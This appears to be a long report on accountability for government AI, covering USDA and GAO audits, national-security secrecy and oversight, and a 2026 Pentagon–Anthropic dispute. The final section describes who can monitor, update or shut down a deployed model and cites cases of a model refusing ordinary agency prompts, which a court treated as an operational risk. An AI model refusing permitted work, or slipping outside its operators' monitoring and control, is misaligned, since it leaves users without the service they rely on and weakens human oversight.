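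The Army turned down those proposals, which would have added more than $500 million a year to the price of its fleet of new combat vehicles. Price is relatively easy to examine because a vendor has to state it before anyone can buy. But a vendor doesn't have to state how often its software mistakes a lorry for a tank unless the buyer asks, and the buyer needs an expert to know how to ask.

The shortage of experts probably makes the other five problems worse. Someone without technical knowledge will find it hard to write a requirement, to judge which data the agency must own or to tell a good test from a sales demonstration. But GAO compiled its list of six problems from officials' complaints, so the list probably reflects what slowed them down better than what they overlooked. None of the six concerns keeping a reliable record of which AI tools an agency has, which was one of the main problems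 at the agriculture department.

### The "high-impact" label

OMB requires testing before deployment only for high-impact AI. This fairly broad category includes decisions about benefits, health, safety and critical infrastructure, and a use can qualify even if a person oversees the decision. OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, including safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure. An official who thinks one of these uses does not meet the definition must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing.

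The definition's weak point is the phrase "a principal basis". An AI tool can contribute to a serious decision without counting as high-impact if the decision rests mainly on something else. If nobody visits a dam because the software ranked it 4,000th, the ranking has in effect determined the decision, but the manager of the dam programme could still plausibly call it just one input alongside the inspectors' experience. M-25-22, the purchasing memorandum, paraphrases the phrase as "the primary basis", which makes the test look narrower still because a decision can have several principal bases but only one primary basis. An official who reads only that memorandum might therefore exempt more tools.

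The best evidence of what happens in practice comes from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), an inspection of all 82 AI uses that the department had listed as operational. The inspectors picked eight uses whose descriptions suggested they might be high-impact and asked for the supporting documents. They found that the office of the chief information officer, which runs the department's technology, had not performed or documented the required reviews. Somebody may have considered a few of the eight and sensibly decided they were harmless, but without a record, neither auditors nor the public can tell.

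OMB memo M-25-21 gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to put its minimum practices for high-impact AI into effect, and USDA missed the deadline. The memo's strongest sanction is that an agency must safely stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply. But an agency that hasn't worked out which of its tools are high-impact doesn't know which ones to stop using, so it keeps them all running.

For tools that do get the label, the rules are demanding. OMB wants tests that reflect expected real-world results. If the agency can't see the model or its code, which is common with commercial products, it must either send the system questions and study the answers, or give the vendor test cases and get the results back. Questioning the system directly is safer, because a vendor that has seen the test cases can tune its model to them. For this reason, M-25-22 advises agencies to keep data for independent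 evaluations away from the vendor. It also advises making those data as similar as possible to the data the system will process in use.

The agency must also complete an impact assessment that, among other things, compares the expected benefits with existing methods, describes the data and sets a schedule for repeating the assessment. Someone in the agency who did not work on the development reviews the assessment. The reviewer's comments go to the person who accepts the risk, who must then sign the assessment. In the earlier power company example, nobody could say who had approved using the forecasting tool to set reserves. A signed assessment of that use would have shown who approved it.

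OMB exempts small, short pilots if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary unless the law or government policy prevents it. Agencies could abuse these exceptions, for example by letting a pilot run for years. But a waiver at least leaves a document that somebody can question, unlike a tool that nobody classified.

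### What an authorisation covers

Before a USDA system goes into operation, a senior official must sign an authorisation to operate. The official reviews the security evidence, can demand changes and accepts the remaining risk on the department's behalf. A 2014 USDA regulation requires this authorisation for every computer system, including those that contractors run. The USDA Office of Inspector General found that 73 of the 82 AI uses began operating without authorisation and were missing from the department's security tracking system. Two of the nine authorised uses lacked required documents in that system.

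According to GovExec's *USDA is using AI, but doesn't have the required controls* (2026), the USDA uses AI to identify supply chain risks, estimate yearly corn and soybean yields, and make recommendations during permitting. The inspector general did not say that all of these uses were among the 73.

Several AI uses may run on one computer system, so the 73 uses may represent fewer than 73 systems. But the chief information officer's office agreed with the finding, so this overlap is unlikely to explain the whole number.

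An authorisation deals mainly with security, so a tool that ranks dams could pass every check and still put the worst dam last. OMB treats accepting AI risks as a separate process from authorising the system, so an agency has to complete both for a high-impact tool. Staff who see a valid authorisation may easily assume that it also covers the AI risks.

The dam software was probably authorised before the vendor added the ranking, so somebody would have to reopen the authorisation to examine the new feature. USDA has agreed to develop a process for reviewing authorised systems when AI is added to them, and expects to finish it by 31 December 2026.

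The USDA Office of Inspector General blamed the gaps on the department's decision to put adopting AI ahead of security and governance. OMB's memo M-25-21 gave agencies some encouragement to do this. It tells them to remove unnecessary bureaucratic requirements and "lean forward" on adoption, although it also says explicitly that existing authorisation rules still apply. USDA met OMB's deadlines for appointing a chief AI officer and publishing a strategy and a compliance plan, but missed those for updating its technology policies and writing a generative AI policy.

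### Lists that depend on the honest and the aware

Congress has required agencies to keep an inventory of their AI use cases since 2022, and OMB has them update it at least once a year and publish a version. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt. At other agencies, auditors, journalists and members of Congress often consult the inventory first, so they may all miss a tool that isn't listed.

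USDA compiles its list of AI uses by asking the people responsible for each one to report it once a year. The USDA Office of Inspector General could not verify that the list was complete or accurate, because the department had no other source to compare it with. Even honest officials may leave tools out. The dam programme's scheduling office, for example, might not report its ranking because it thinks of it as just another column on the screen. An employee who uses an unapproved chatbot has a reason not to report it. The inspectors call such unapproved use "shadow AI" and warn that it can leak sensitive data.

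An auditor could estimate how many AI tools are missing from a department's inventory by comparing it with a second, independent source. Suppose the inventory lists 82 tools, and network logs show 40 in use, of which 30 are in the inventory. This suggests that the inventory includes about three-quarters of the department's tools, so the true total is about 109 and about 27 are missing. The method assumes that tools in the logs are as likely as any others to be in the inventory. Both sources might omit AI that runs inside other software, which would make the true total higher.

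Inventories also go out of date. The inspectors began work in July 2025 but had to use the 2024 list, because USDA did not publish the next one until January 2026. The department promised to introduce a checklist by 30 June 2026 for all technology purchases. It requires buyers to confirm that any AI is in the inventory and that somebody has determined its impact, and the chief AI officer or a delegate can refuse the purchase. This should catch most new contracts, but it would miss free features that vendors add to software the department already owns.

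The energy department seems to have similar trouble. According to MeriTalk, its inspector general reported in December 2025 that it had no department-wide framework for governing AI and cybersecurity and needed clearer lines of authority. That finding came in a yearly overview of management challenges, so it is less specific than USDA's count of 73. USDA is probably not unique, then, but these two cases don't show how the average department performs.

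### Lessons that stay with one team

OMB requires agencies to monitor high-impact tools in use for unexpected results and for changes in the system, its data or the setting where people use it. A significant change of purpose counts as a modification even if the software stays the same. A federal agency in the power company's position would therefore have had to reassess its forecasting tool.

Monitoring also produces knowledge that other buyers could use. FEMA staff discovered that their damage-assessment model was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling. They also expected it to make mistakes in regions unlike those in its training images, a serious limitation for an agency that works nationwide. They told the vendor but did not document what they said. GAO found that FEMA had recently decided to keep using the vendor for another 12 months, and that colleagues elsewhere who used the same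 contract might never learn of the problem.

VA lost knowledge in a similar way. It had paid for a tool that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts. Officials concluded that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost and dropped it in January 2023, before it went into full use. That sound decision shows that agencies do sometimes examine AI properly. But the officials did not write up what they had learned, even though VA has several other AI projects on suicide prevention.

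GAO found that none of the four agencies in its sample systematically collected lessons from AI purchases. OMB has told GSA to create a shared online collection of useful contract clauses, tools and advice, but the agencies were not ready to contribute because their policies did not require anyone to record the material. Officials at all four agencies said they had to work out for themselves how to buy AI. All four accepted GAO's recommendation to require the collection of lessons, and the Department of Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026.

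Individual teams did learn from experience. After the trouble with Maven's early contracts, its managers wrote increasingly specific requirements into later ones. They also gave small contracts to several vendors and tested what each delivered before committing to a larger purchase. For USAi, GSA runs a set of performance tests on leading models over time, partly to find out whether a new version is worth its often much higher price. If the dam agency could copy terms and tests like these, it would have less to invent and could probably buy faster.

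### Checking documents and checking answers

The USDA inspectors interviewed officials, read policies and compared the department's records with the rules. These methods are a sensible way to check whether anyone approved 82 uses of AI, and a small team can apply them in a few months. But they can't show whether the estimates of the corn harvest are accurate. To learn that, an auditor has to test the system on cases with known answers and count its mistakes.

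For the dam ranking, the agency could take 400 dams that engineers have recently inspected, 40 of which urgently need repair. It would hide the engineers' findings, have the software rank all 400, and count how many of the 40 urgent dams the software places in its top 40. Suppose the software finds 28, while the agency's old method of visiting the oldest dams first would have found 15. The software is clearly better. If the 12 it missed are all earth dams under thick vegetation, which hides the cracks in photographs, the agency has also learned not to rely on it for dams like these.

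An agency's paperwork doesn't show how well its ranking will do on this test. One agency could have every signature in place and a ranking that finds only 10 of the 40, while another has no signatures and a ranking that finds 38. An auditor who checks only documents would pass the first and criticise the second.

Testing the software becomes harder once it decides where inspectors go, because the agency stops collecting evidence about the dams it ranks low. The agency's records will then seem to confirm the ranking even if it is wrong. To avoid this, the agency has to keep some visits for dams chosen at random from the 9,000 that didn't make the list. If it visits 50 and finds none in urgent need of repair, by the rule of three up to 6% of the 9,000, or 540 dams, could still be in that condition. Reducing that figure to 1%, or 90 dams, would take 300 visits with the same result, nearly a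 third of the inspectors' year.

Auditors have good reasons to check mostly documents. Tests are expensive and need experts agencies can't find, while a missing document at least indicates where a test might be worth the money. Investigators also need documents after a failure to find out who knew what. USDA told its inspectors that it was considering a contract with an outside company to test and validate its AI products, but had set no date as of March 2026.

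### Does a missing signature do any harm?

A missing authorisation does not in itself harm anyone. The USDA Office of Inspector General reported no data breach or wrong decision resulting from the 73 missing authorisations, and wrote only that the department's AI "could be vulnerable". A model can estimate the soybean harvest well without authorisation. Many of the 73 uses may be minor, and taking months to authorise them all to the same standard would leave the department less time for the few important ones.

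This is a fair defence of USDA, but the lack of reported harm is weak evidence that none occurred. The inspectors checked for controls but did not test the models or look for people who had been treated wrongly because of one. A department that can't identify its high-impact tools can't easily tell which 73 uses, or which 7, deserve the most attention. The argument for concentrating on important cases therefore depends on reviews that USDA had not documented.

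Slow purchasing also does harm, though inspectors general don't list the benefits people miss when an agency buys nothing. VA leaders told GAO that market research and approvals delay many agencies, that approving a contract alone can take up to a year, and that at this pace they are no longer buying innovation. In a White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the Federal Chief Information Officer's office blamed bureaucracy and outdated purchasing processes for most of a widening gap in AI adoption. If FEMA had insisted on a new contract with full testing rights, it would have missed its deadlines, and communities would have had to write their disaster plans without the tool.

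But much of that delay comes from general government contracting procedures, and very little comes from testing the AI. Officials told GAO that they would welcome contract terms their agencies had already vetted. With such terms, FEMA might have met its deadline and still had the right to test.

These audits can also be read as evidence that oversight works, though slowly. An independent office asked USDA awkward questions and published the answers. The department agreed to all four recommendations, set dates for carrying them out, and must produce evidence before it can close each one. That comes close to what Bovens means by accountability and is more than most private companies would have to do. But USDA's last fixes are due in December 2026, for gaps that auditors found in a 2024 inventory. If auditors took two years to reach the dam agency, its inspectors would by then have made 2,000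 visits on the software's advice, and the dams near the bottom of the ranking might not have been visited at all.

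## How does secrecy weaken oversight?

The inspectors who examined the agriculture department's AI could read its records and publish their findings. If the same 82 tools had belonged to an intelligence agency, few outsiders would have known they existed, and an inspector who found a fault might have been unable to tell the public. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that AI makes this old problem much worse. She calls an opaque model inside a secret institution a "double black box", also the title of her 2025 book.

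### Deeks's argument

National-security agencies were hard to oversee long before they used AI. They classify much of their work, Congress depends on them for information, and judges usually defer to them. In *The Double Black Box*, a Just Security essay published before the book, Deeks adds that users and even programmers generally can't see how an AI system reaches a recommendation. When an agency uses such a system for a secret decision, outsiders can't see the decision and the officials who make it can't fully explain it.

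Suppose an intelligence agency uses a model to search millions of phone records for people who may be working for an arms smuggler. Deeks would ask whether the search is lawful, whether it works, who is accountable for mistakes and what reasons the agency can give.

A government lawyer can ask a human analyst which records she used, but to check an AI model, the lawyer has to trace its training data and find out whether the agency obtained all of it lawfully. This is even harder if a contractor trained the model. In *Losing public law values*, a book excerpt from the Miller Center, Deeks writes that influence also passes from lawyers to engineers, who decide what the model should prioritise. She recalls that intelligence officials once misunderstood a National Security Agency surveillance tool, which did not involve AI, and misdescribed it to the court that supervises such surveillance.

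Secrecy also reduces the number of people who might spot a bad idea, and AI reduces it further because many officials can't judge the technology. The staff of the National Security Commission on AI, an expert group that Congress created, interviewed officials who admitted that they did not understand basic AI concepts. The commission finished its work in 2021, so some of those officials may understand AI better now.

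Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to trace. After an American drone strike kills civilians, observers often can't tell whether the Pentagon or the CIA carried it out. If a model helped to choose the target, they also need to know whether the fault lay with its developer, the data suppliers or the officer who relied on it. Deeks calls this "double unaccountability". Officials can already withhold their reasons as classified, and when they rely on a model, they may have little more than a score to show even a judge with full clearance.

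Deeks's argument seems strongest on legality and reasons. It is weaker on whether a tool works, because a tester can count a model's mistakes without understanding how it makes them, as the dam agency could have done. Secrecy is the bigger obstacle to that kind of testing, since an outside tester can't get the cases. At a 2025 discussion of the book, Georgetown law professor Martin Lederman asked whether generally accurate AI differs in kind from the secret techniques that agencies already use, according to Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box*. It may not differ much in accuracy, but an overseer can cross-examine an analyst about why she suspected someone and can't do that with a model that ranks phone numbers.

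### Who can look on the public's behalf

Most citizens can't see secret operations, and often shouldn't, so someone has to scrutinize them on the public's behalf. In an earlier article, *Secrecy Surrogates*, Deeks described three groups that she thought other scholars had overlooked: technology companies, states and cities, and foreign allies. Each has information or equipment that the federal government needs, so officials have to persuade them that a secret operation makes sense. These groups can also object in private, without leaking anything. Their influence lasts only as long as the government needs their cooperation.

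Allies may be the most useful of the three for military AI, because they are likely to see some of the tools that American forces bring to joint operations. They can resist American intelligence judgements, as several governments did when they disputed warnings about equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. But allies have their own interests to protect and won't see tools that the United States uses alone. States and cities know a good deal about elections and local infrastructure but very little about how the Pentagon finds targets.

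Deeks has become more pessimistic about technology companies, which she thinks have lost interest in the ethics of their products since she began the book. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal research group, is even more sceptical. In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (2025), she points out that AI companies urge the government to adopt their technology and warn that regulation would hamper it.

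Deeks also relies on government lawyers, who can give early advice on whether to use a model at all and which data to keep out of it. Lederman told the panel that these lawyers can no longer do this, because intelligence staff under Trump must give the president what he wants or lose their jobs. Lederman spoke as a critic of the administration, and outsiders would find it hard to detect a lawyer's private objection.

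For these reasons, Deeks still wants Congress to do most of the oversight. She proposes a law, modelled on the rules for covert action, that would require the president to approve high-risk uses of AI and officials to report them to Congress. Patel thinks that model would be difficult to apply, because a covert action is a distinct event that someone authorises on a particular day, whereas a system that marks objects on a commander's map may run day and night. Congress would have to decide which of the system's thousands of outputs should be reported, and Patel doubts that members and their staff have the expertise to judge the reports.

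In March 2026, Deeks told an audience at Carnegie Mellon University that none of these substitutes provides comprehensive oversight (Handrinos, 2026, *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*). She also doubted that countries could enforce an agreement to give up particular uses of AI, and expected Congress to keep taking small steps unless a major crisis prompted it to do more.

### What the exemptions leave out

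General rules for AI usually exclude national security. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, which may write their own rules. Because the exclusion is limited to those purposes, the Act applies if an army lends image-recognition software to the police for use at a demonstration, but a regulator would have to learn of the loan before it could enforce the Act.

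The US budget office's two memoranda of April 2025 do not cover national-security systems. Whether a system belongs in that category depends on its function as well as its owner. The law includes intelligence, weapons and command systems but excludes routine business software such as payroll. The memoranda therefore probably cover a Pentagon chatbot that answers questions about pay, but they do not cover the Maven targeting system.

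The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies don't have to contribute to the public inventory of federal AI. A journalist who finds no entry for a tool at one of these agencies therefore can't tell whether the tool is secret, harmless or non-existent.

In a 2022 audit, GAO found that the Pentagon's first AI inventory, intended for the department's own leaders and for Congress, similarly left out classified activities. Officials said later versions would address this. They have since produced a plan for the inventory that satisfied GAO's recommendation, but the plan does not establish that the inventory is complete.

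### The cancelled memorandum

For about 19 months, the United States had separate rules for much of the AI that these exemptions leave out. Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes NSM-25, the memorandum that President Biden's White House issued on 24 October 2024. NSM-25 covered AI used in national-security systems or for military or intelligence purposes. A companion framework listed prohibited uses and set minimum practices for risky ones.

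Biden's rules required agencies to compile a yearly inventory of national-security AI with a high impact on rights and safety, but they did not have to publish it, as Patel explains. Officials overseeing AI also had to report to the head of their agency every year and release as much of the report as practicable. An inspector could have used the inventory to decide what to examine, and the public would have had at least a summary to question.

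Neither document is in force today. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds and replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance". It does not name the companion framework, but "associated guidance" almost certainly includes it. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says that Biden's memorandum burdened agencies with ideological mandates and encouraged a dangerous dependence on single vendors.

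Trump gave the budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a new policy with reporting requirements. He asked them to keep it as consistent with the civilian rules as they thought appropriate. A classified annex was due the same day. Defence and intelligence officials had until 3 October to propose standard methods for testing national-security AI. Two White House officials would review those methods before any publication.

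*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a statement from the civil-liberties group EPIC, accuses Trump of paying lip service to constitutional rights. This is a little unfair, because he forbids the use of AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance, requires testing, and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for following the law. But the memorandum does not mention Congress or itself require an inventory. In Bovens's terms, Trump has named the actors who must answer, but not the forum outside the executive that may question them. The new policy could name one, although outsiders will be able to check only the parts that officials publish.

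Biden created his inventory and Trump cancelled it, both without a vote in Congress. Patel quotes Deeks's observation that only the executive has imposed substantive rules on its own development and use of national-security AI. A president who finds such rules inconvenient can quickly replace them.

### What legislative committees may see

Elected committees have a stronger claim than companies or allies to see secret information on the public's behalf, but the laws that give them access often stop them from examining a particular operation. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compared such laws in six democracies. It examined whether each committee could lawfully learn, within 72 hours, that its government had authorised an autonomous cyber weapon, meaning software that can attack computer networks without a person approving each attack.

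| Oversight body | Access to classified material | Particular operations under way |
|---|---|---|
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Yes, and it can demand information | No, unless it and the prime minister agree that the operation is not ongoing |
| US congressional intelligence committees | Yes, and they can demand information | Yes for covert action, but not for all military operations |
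| German parliamentary control panel | The government must inform it but can refuse in some cases | Armed forces' cyber units are outside its remit |
| French parliamentary intelligence delegation | Yes, with limited power to demand it | No, and it cannot see the government's instructions either |
| Australian joint intelligence committee | Yes, and it can demand information | No, and past and planned operations are also excluded |
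| Indian standing committee on defence | Only what the government volunteers | No |

Five of the six have some legal route to classified material, but Malik and colleagues conclude that only the American one might be able to receive the notice. They think governments agreed to share secrets on the understanding that legislators would not second-guess operations in progress. The British committee is in an especially awkward position because the prime minister helps decide whether it may examine the prime minister's own government.

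The American exception is narrow. The intelligence committees learn about covert action, but military cyber operations come under other laws and are reported to the defence committees. Those committees must receive written notice within 48 hours of an operation to kill or capture a specific person, or of a "sensitive" military cyber operation, a category that covers certain offensive attacks. Malik and colleagues discuss only a separate duty to brief the committees each quarter on the previous one. An attack that doesn't count as sensitive may come up only in that briefing, so the committees might first hear in April about one that began on 2 January. Even the 48-hour notice comes after the operation, so neither duty ensures that the committees learn of an authorisation when officials give it.

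Malik and colleagues have not tested their proposal empirically. Nobody has tried to send a committee such a notice, and the comparison rests on their own reading of the statutes. They asked three copies of a language model to classify the same laws. The copies agreed exactly with the authors on only 53% of the entries, though all three also found that just one of the six bodies could receive the notice. The copies may well make the same mistakes, so a lawyer's reading of the clauses would be a better check. The paper covers formal powers for cyber weapons, but a committee may learn more in private conversation than the law requires.

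Malik and colleagues found a less rigid arrangement in Canada, which was not among the six. A minister there can stop a committee of parliamentarians from reviewing an ongoing activity if the review would do harm, but the minister has to give reasons, and the committee can review the activity once it ends. This suggests that a government can protect an operation without permanently exempting it from review.

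Legal access is of limited use to a committee that doesn't understand what it receives. The six-country comparison did not count technical staff. In her essay, Deeks blames thin staffing and limited expertise for part of Congress's difficulty, and in the book she adds that Congress was poorly educated about AI at least until mid-2023. An experienced member may know which questions to ask about an air strike but not know that a model's 2% error rate on desert images may be a poor guide to its performance in a city.

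### Judges, inspectors and a board without a quorum

Britain allows some independent experts to see operations that its parliamentary committee can't. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a judicial commissioner must approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants before they take effect, except in urgent cases, and inspectors later check how the agencies used them. The commissioners also have a panel of technology advisers. The commissioners oversee surveillance rather than military targeting, so they are only a partial answer, but they show that an outsider can examine secret work in progress. In 2025, the parliamentary committee complained that it was short of staff and relied on the Cabinet Office, parts of which it oversees, to provide them.

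American inspectors general work inside the departments they audit and have wide access to classified records. But the defence secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from auditing operational plans or intelligence matters if he thinks national security requires it, though he must explain his decision to Congress. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. That September a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. Their offices kept working, as the audit at the agriculture department shows, but an inspector general who expects dismissal may hesitate to publish an embarrassing finding.

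The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board comes closest to what Deeks wants, an independent body of experts within the executive that can read classified files. It has five seats and needs three members to act. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democrats, which left only one member. The board did issue a report that year on airport facial recognition. Its task is to protect privacy and civil liberties in counterterrorism programmes, so even a full board would have no obvious reason to examine a model used to find missile launchers abroad. Patel thinks it would need a much wider mission and far more money to review national-security AI in general.

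### When secrecy is justified

Enemies can use what they learn about a weapon's faults. Suppose a model detects 95% of missile launchers in open ground but only 40% of those under a certain kind of netting. If the enemy covers only one launcher in ten with this netting, the model detects nearly 90% of all launchers. If the enemy reads the test report, it can cover them all and reduce detection to 40%. Soldiers threatened by those launchers would have good reason to object to publishing the report.

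Even a careful committee adds some risk of a leak. If each person who knows a secret has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, a group of 100 has about a 9.5% chance of a leak that year. Adding 20 legislators and staff raises this to about 11.3%. That increase may be acceptable for oversight of a large programme, but adding 20 people matters more for an operation that only ten people know about. Legislators who take part in a decision as it happens may also find it harder to criticise it later, which is another argument for keeping them out of operations in progress.

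These arguments support keeping details from the public for a time, and in some cases from most of Congress, but they are much weaker reasons for keeping details from every outsider. The enemy in the example would gain a lot from knowing about the netting, much less from knowing the overall detection rate, and almost nothing from knowing that an independent tester had examined the model. A government can therefore announce that a test took place and give the results to people with clearance.

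GAO's 2022 audit of the Pentagon's AI is the public version of a report it had issued a month earlier, without the information that the department considered sensitive. The US government has also released edited opinions of its foreign-intelligence surveillance court, which taught the public a good deal about programmes that had been secret for years. Patel concludes that officials could publish more about national-security AI than people commonly assume.

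Secrecy can also hide faults from the agencies that need to know about them. If an intelligence agency finds that a model performs badly in fog but classifies the result so that too few people can see it, an army unit may later use the same model in fog. Trump's memorandum calls for the agencies to share data and models with one another, and sharing test results would help too.

### Reports to Congress, drafted by AI

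Congress learns much of what it knows about the armed forces from reports it requires by law. Emil Michael said in June 2026 that he could give GenAI.mil the relevant papers and have it draft such a report in five hours instead of 200. Another official, Jacob Glassman, had told a short-staffed team to try the same thing. He said that a week later the team called the result its best report in five years, according to ChatAI. ChatAI's article is an AI-generated summary of reporting by the news site Ars Technica, so its details may be inaccurate.

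The officials have a real problem. The number of reports that Congress requires from the Pentagon rose from just over 500 in 2000 to more than 1,400 in 2020, and GAO found that identifying a requirement and assigning it to the right team could alone take three to six months. Committees benefit when reports are clear and arrive on time.

The effect on accountability depends on how officials would have spent the other 195 hours. If they would have spent them formatting and rewriting, Congress loses nothing. But they would probably have spent some of that time telephoning programme offices, noticing that two figures don't match and finding out why. A chatbot that works only from the papers will repeat whatever is in them, and it can't include a failed test that nobody wrote up. It may also invent a fact, and a hurried official might not notice.

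It isn't clear how the Pentagon checks these drafts before sending them. Deeks worried in her book that legislators might not know whether officials had used AI to write an important intelligence report, and reports on the Pentagon's own AI now raise the same concern. Under Bovens's definition, an actor must explain its conduct. An official can meet that requirement by checking an AI draft carefully before signing it. If the official signs it unread, there may be nobody in the department who can defend the account Congress receives.

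### The renamed office's website

The public has also lost some basic information about who runs the Pentagon's AI. After the Super Intelligence Office (SIO) took its new name in November 2026, staff redesigned its website. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that by 24 November the site's leadership page listed only the head, Cameron Stanley, and his deputy, Andrew Mapes. Earlier versions had named other officials.

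Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directs the Maven Smart System. Colonel Molly Solsbury took the post in August, but an anonymous source told Vincent that she no longer held it and that several other senior jobs were vacant. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official who now runs an AI company, said reorganisations are normal but "who runs a program like Maven isn’t a minor detail."

The gap may be temporary, since the office was still changing the site, and Stanley has said that its programmes will continue without interruption. A presidential order to change some words in official documents does not require removing names. Secrecy is also a weak reason to remove them, because the department had identified Maven's director only three months earlier and an enemy could hardly use the name to defeat the software. The department also withdrew its public weapons-test reports that year,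 but it could at least argue that those exposed weaknesses.

Members of Congress can presumably get the name by asking. Soldiers or suppliers who find a fault in Maven may not know whom to tell. GAO wants a document that sets out who does what in the department's AI work. It might help them, but in August 2026 officials were still coordinating it and expected to finish by April 2027.

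## Who is in control, the government or the company that supplies the AI?

If a soldier reports a fault in Maven to the right official, the Pentagon may still be unable to repair it because a private company trained the model. Only the department can stop using the model, and only the company can train a better one. In 2026, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic disagreed about which of them decides what a model may be used for. Their lawsuits revealed an unusual amount about how they had divided control in practice.

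### What each side keeps after a sale

Control depends largely on where the model runs. Most customers use a commercial chatbot over the internet, and it runs on computers that the supplier owns or rents. For classified work, the government may run its own copy on a network that the supplier can't reach.

| | Supplier's online service | Copy on a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The supplier can change them | They stay fixed until the buyer installs a new model |
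| Refusals | They come from training and from filters the supplier can adjust | They come mainly from training |
| Usage terms | The supplier can block users who break them | The supplier has only the contract |
| Logs | The supplier can usually see them | The buyer holds them |
| Switching off | Either side can do it | Only the buyer can do it |

In both cases the buyer supplies the data, chooses the tasks and gives orders to the people who act on the output.

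The right-hand column describes Claude Gov, the version of Anthropic's Claude models for national-security users. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. Once Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it can't view the model's prompts, alter it or shut it down. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it. A monitoring tool gives each prompt a risk score, but it can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores. If a unit used Claude Gov for something the contract forbade, Anthropic would have no technical means of stopping it and would probably never find out.

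Each side can therefore leave the other unable to explain a failure. Suppose an analyst asks the model to summarise 500 intercepted messages, and the summary omits a warning that a building is a school. The department has the messages, the prompt and the summary, and it can run the same model again to see whether the omission recurs. But it doesn't have the training data, which might explain why the model overlooks such warnings. The company has the training data but may not know that the summary exists, so an inquiry would need evidence from both.

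A supplier can also influence a model it no longer controls through the way it trained the model. In 2025, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of their prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve this. A buyer can test for refusals beforehand, but passing the tests can't rule out rare refusals, even if the supplier accepts every term the Pentagon asks for.

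### The dispute over "any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial terms and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but they always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon nevertheless gave the company a top-secret facility clearance.

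That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two exclusions. In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary, exchanged draft terms by email from December to March. Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that their concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree.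 Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the exclusions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others that relied on it up to six months to do so. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

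### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts on 9 March. It has won in one and lost in the other.

Section 3252 of the defence code lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national-security systems because of the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. On 26 March, Judge Lin (2026) blocked the government's measures against Anthropic but said the Pentagon could still switch to other suppliers. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The government had by then backed away from its claim that Anthropic could enter and alter a deployed model. Lin concluded that officials had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them publicly, and that they had given it no chance to respond first.

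The other law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, it covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage or manipulate a system or introduce unwanted functions into it. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, hears challenges under this law. The court declined to suspend the designation in April and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one.

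The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without meaning any harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. They thought it was, because a model that refused to cooperate during an operation might lead to deaths. They relied on the refusals at the health agency and on evidence that Anthropic had claimed a potential operation would breach its terms. It also counted against Anthropic that it had trained the model and could in theory update it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law, too, required malicious intent.

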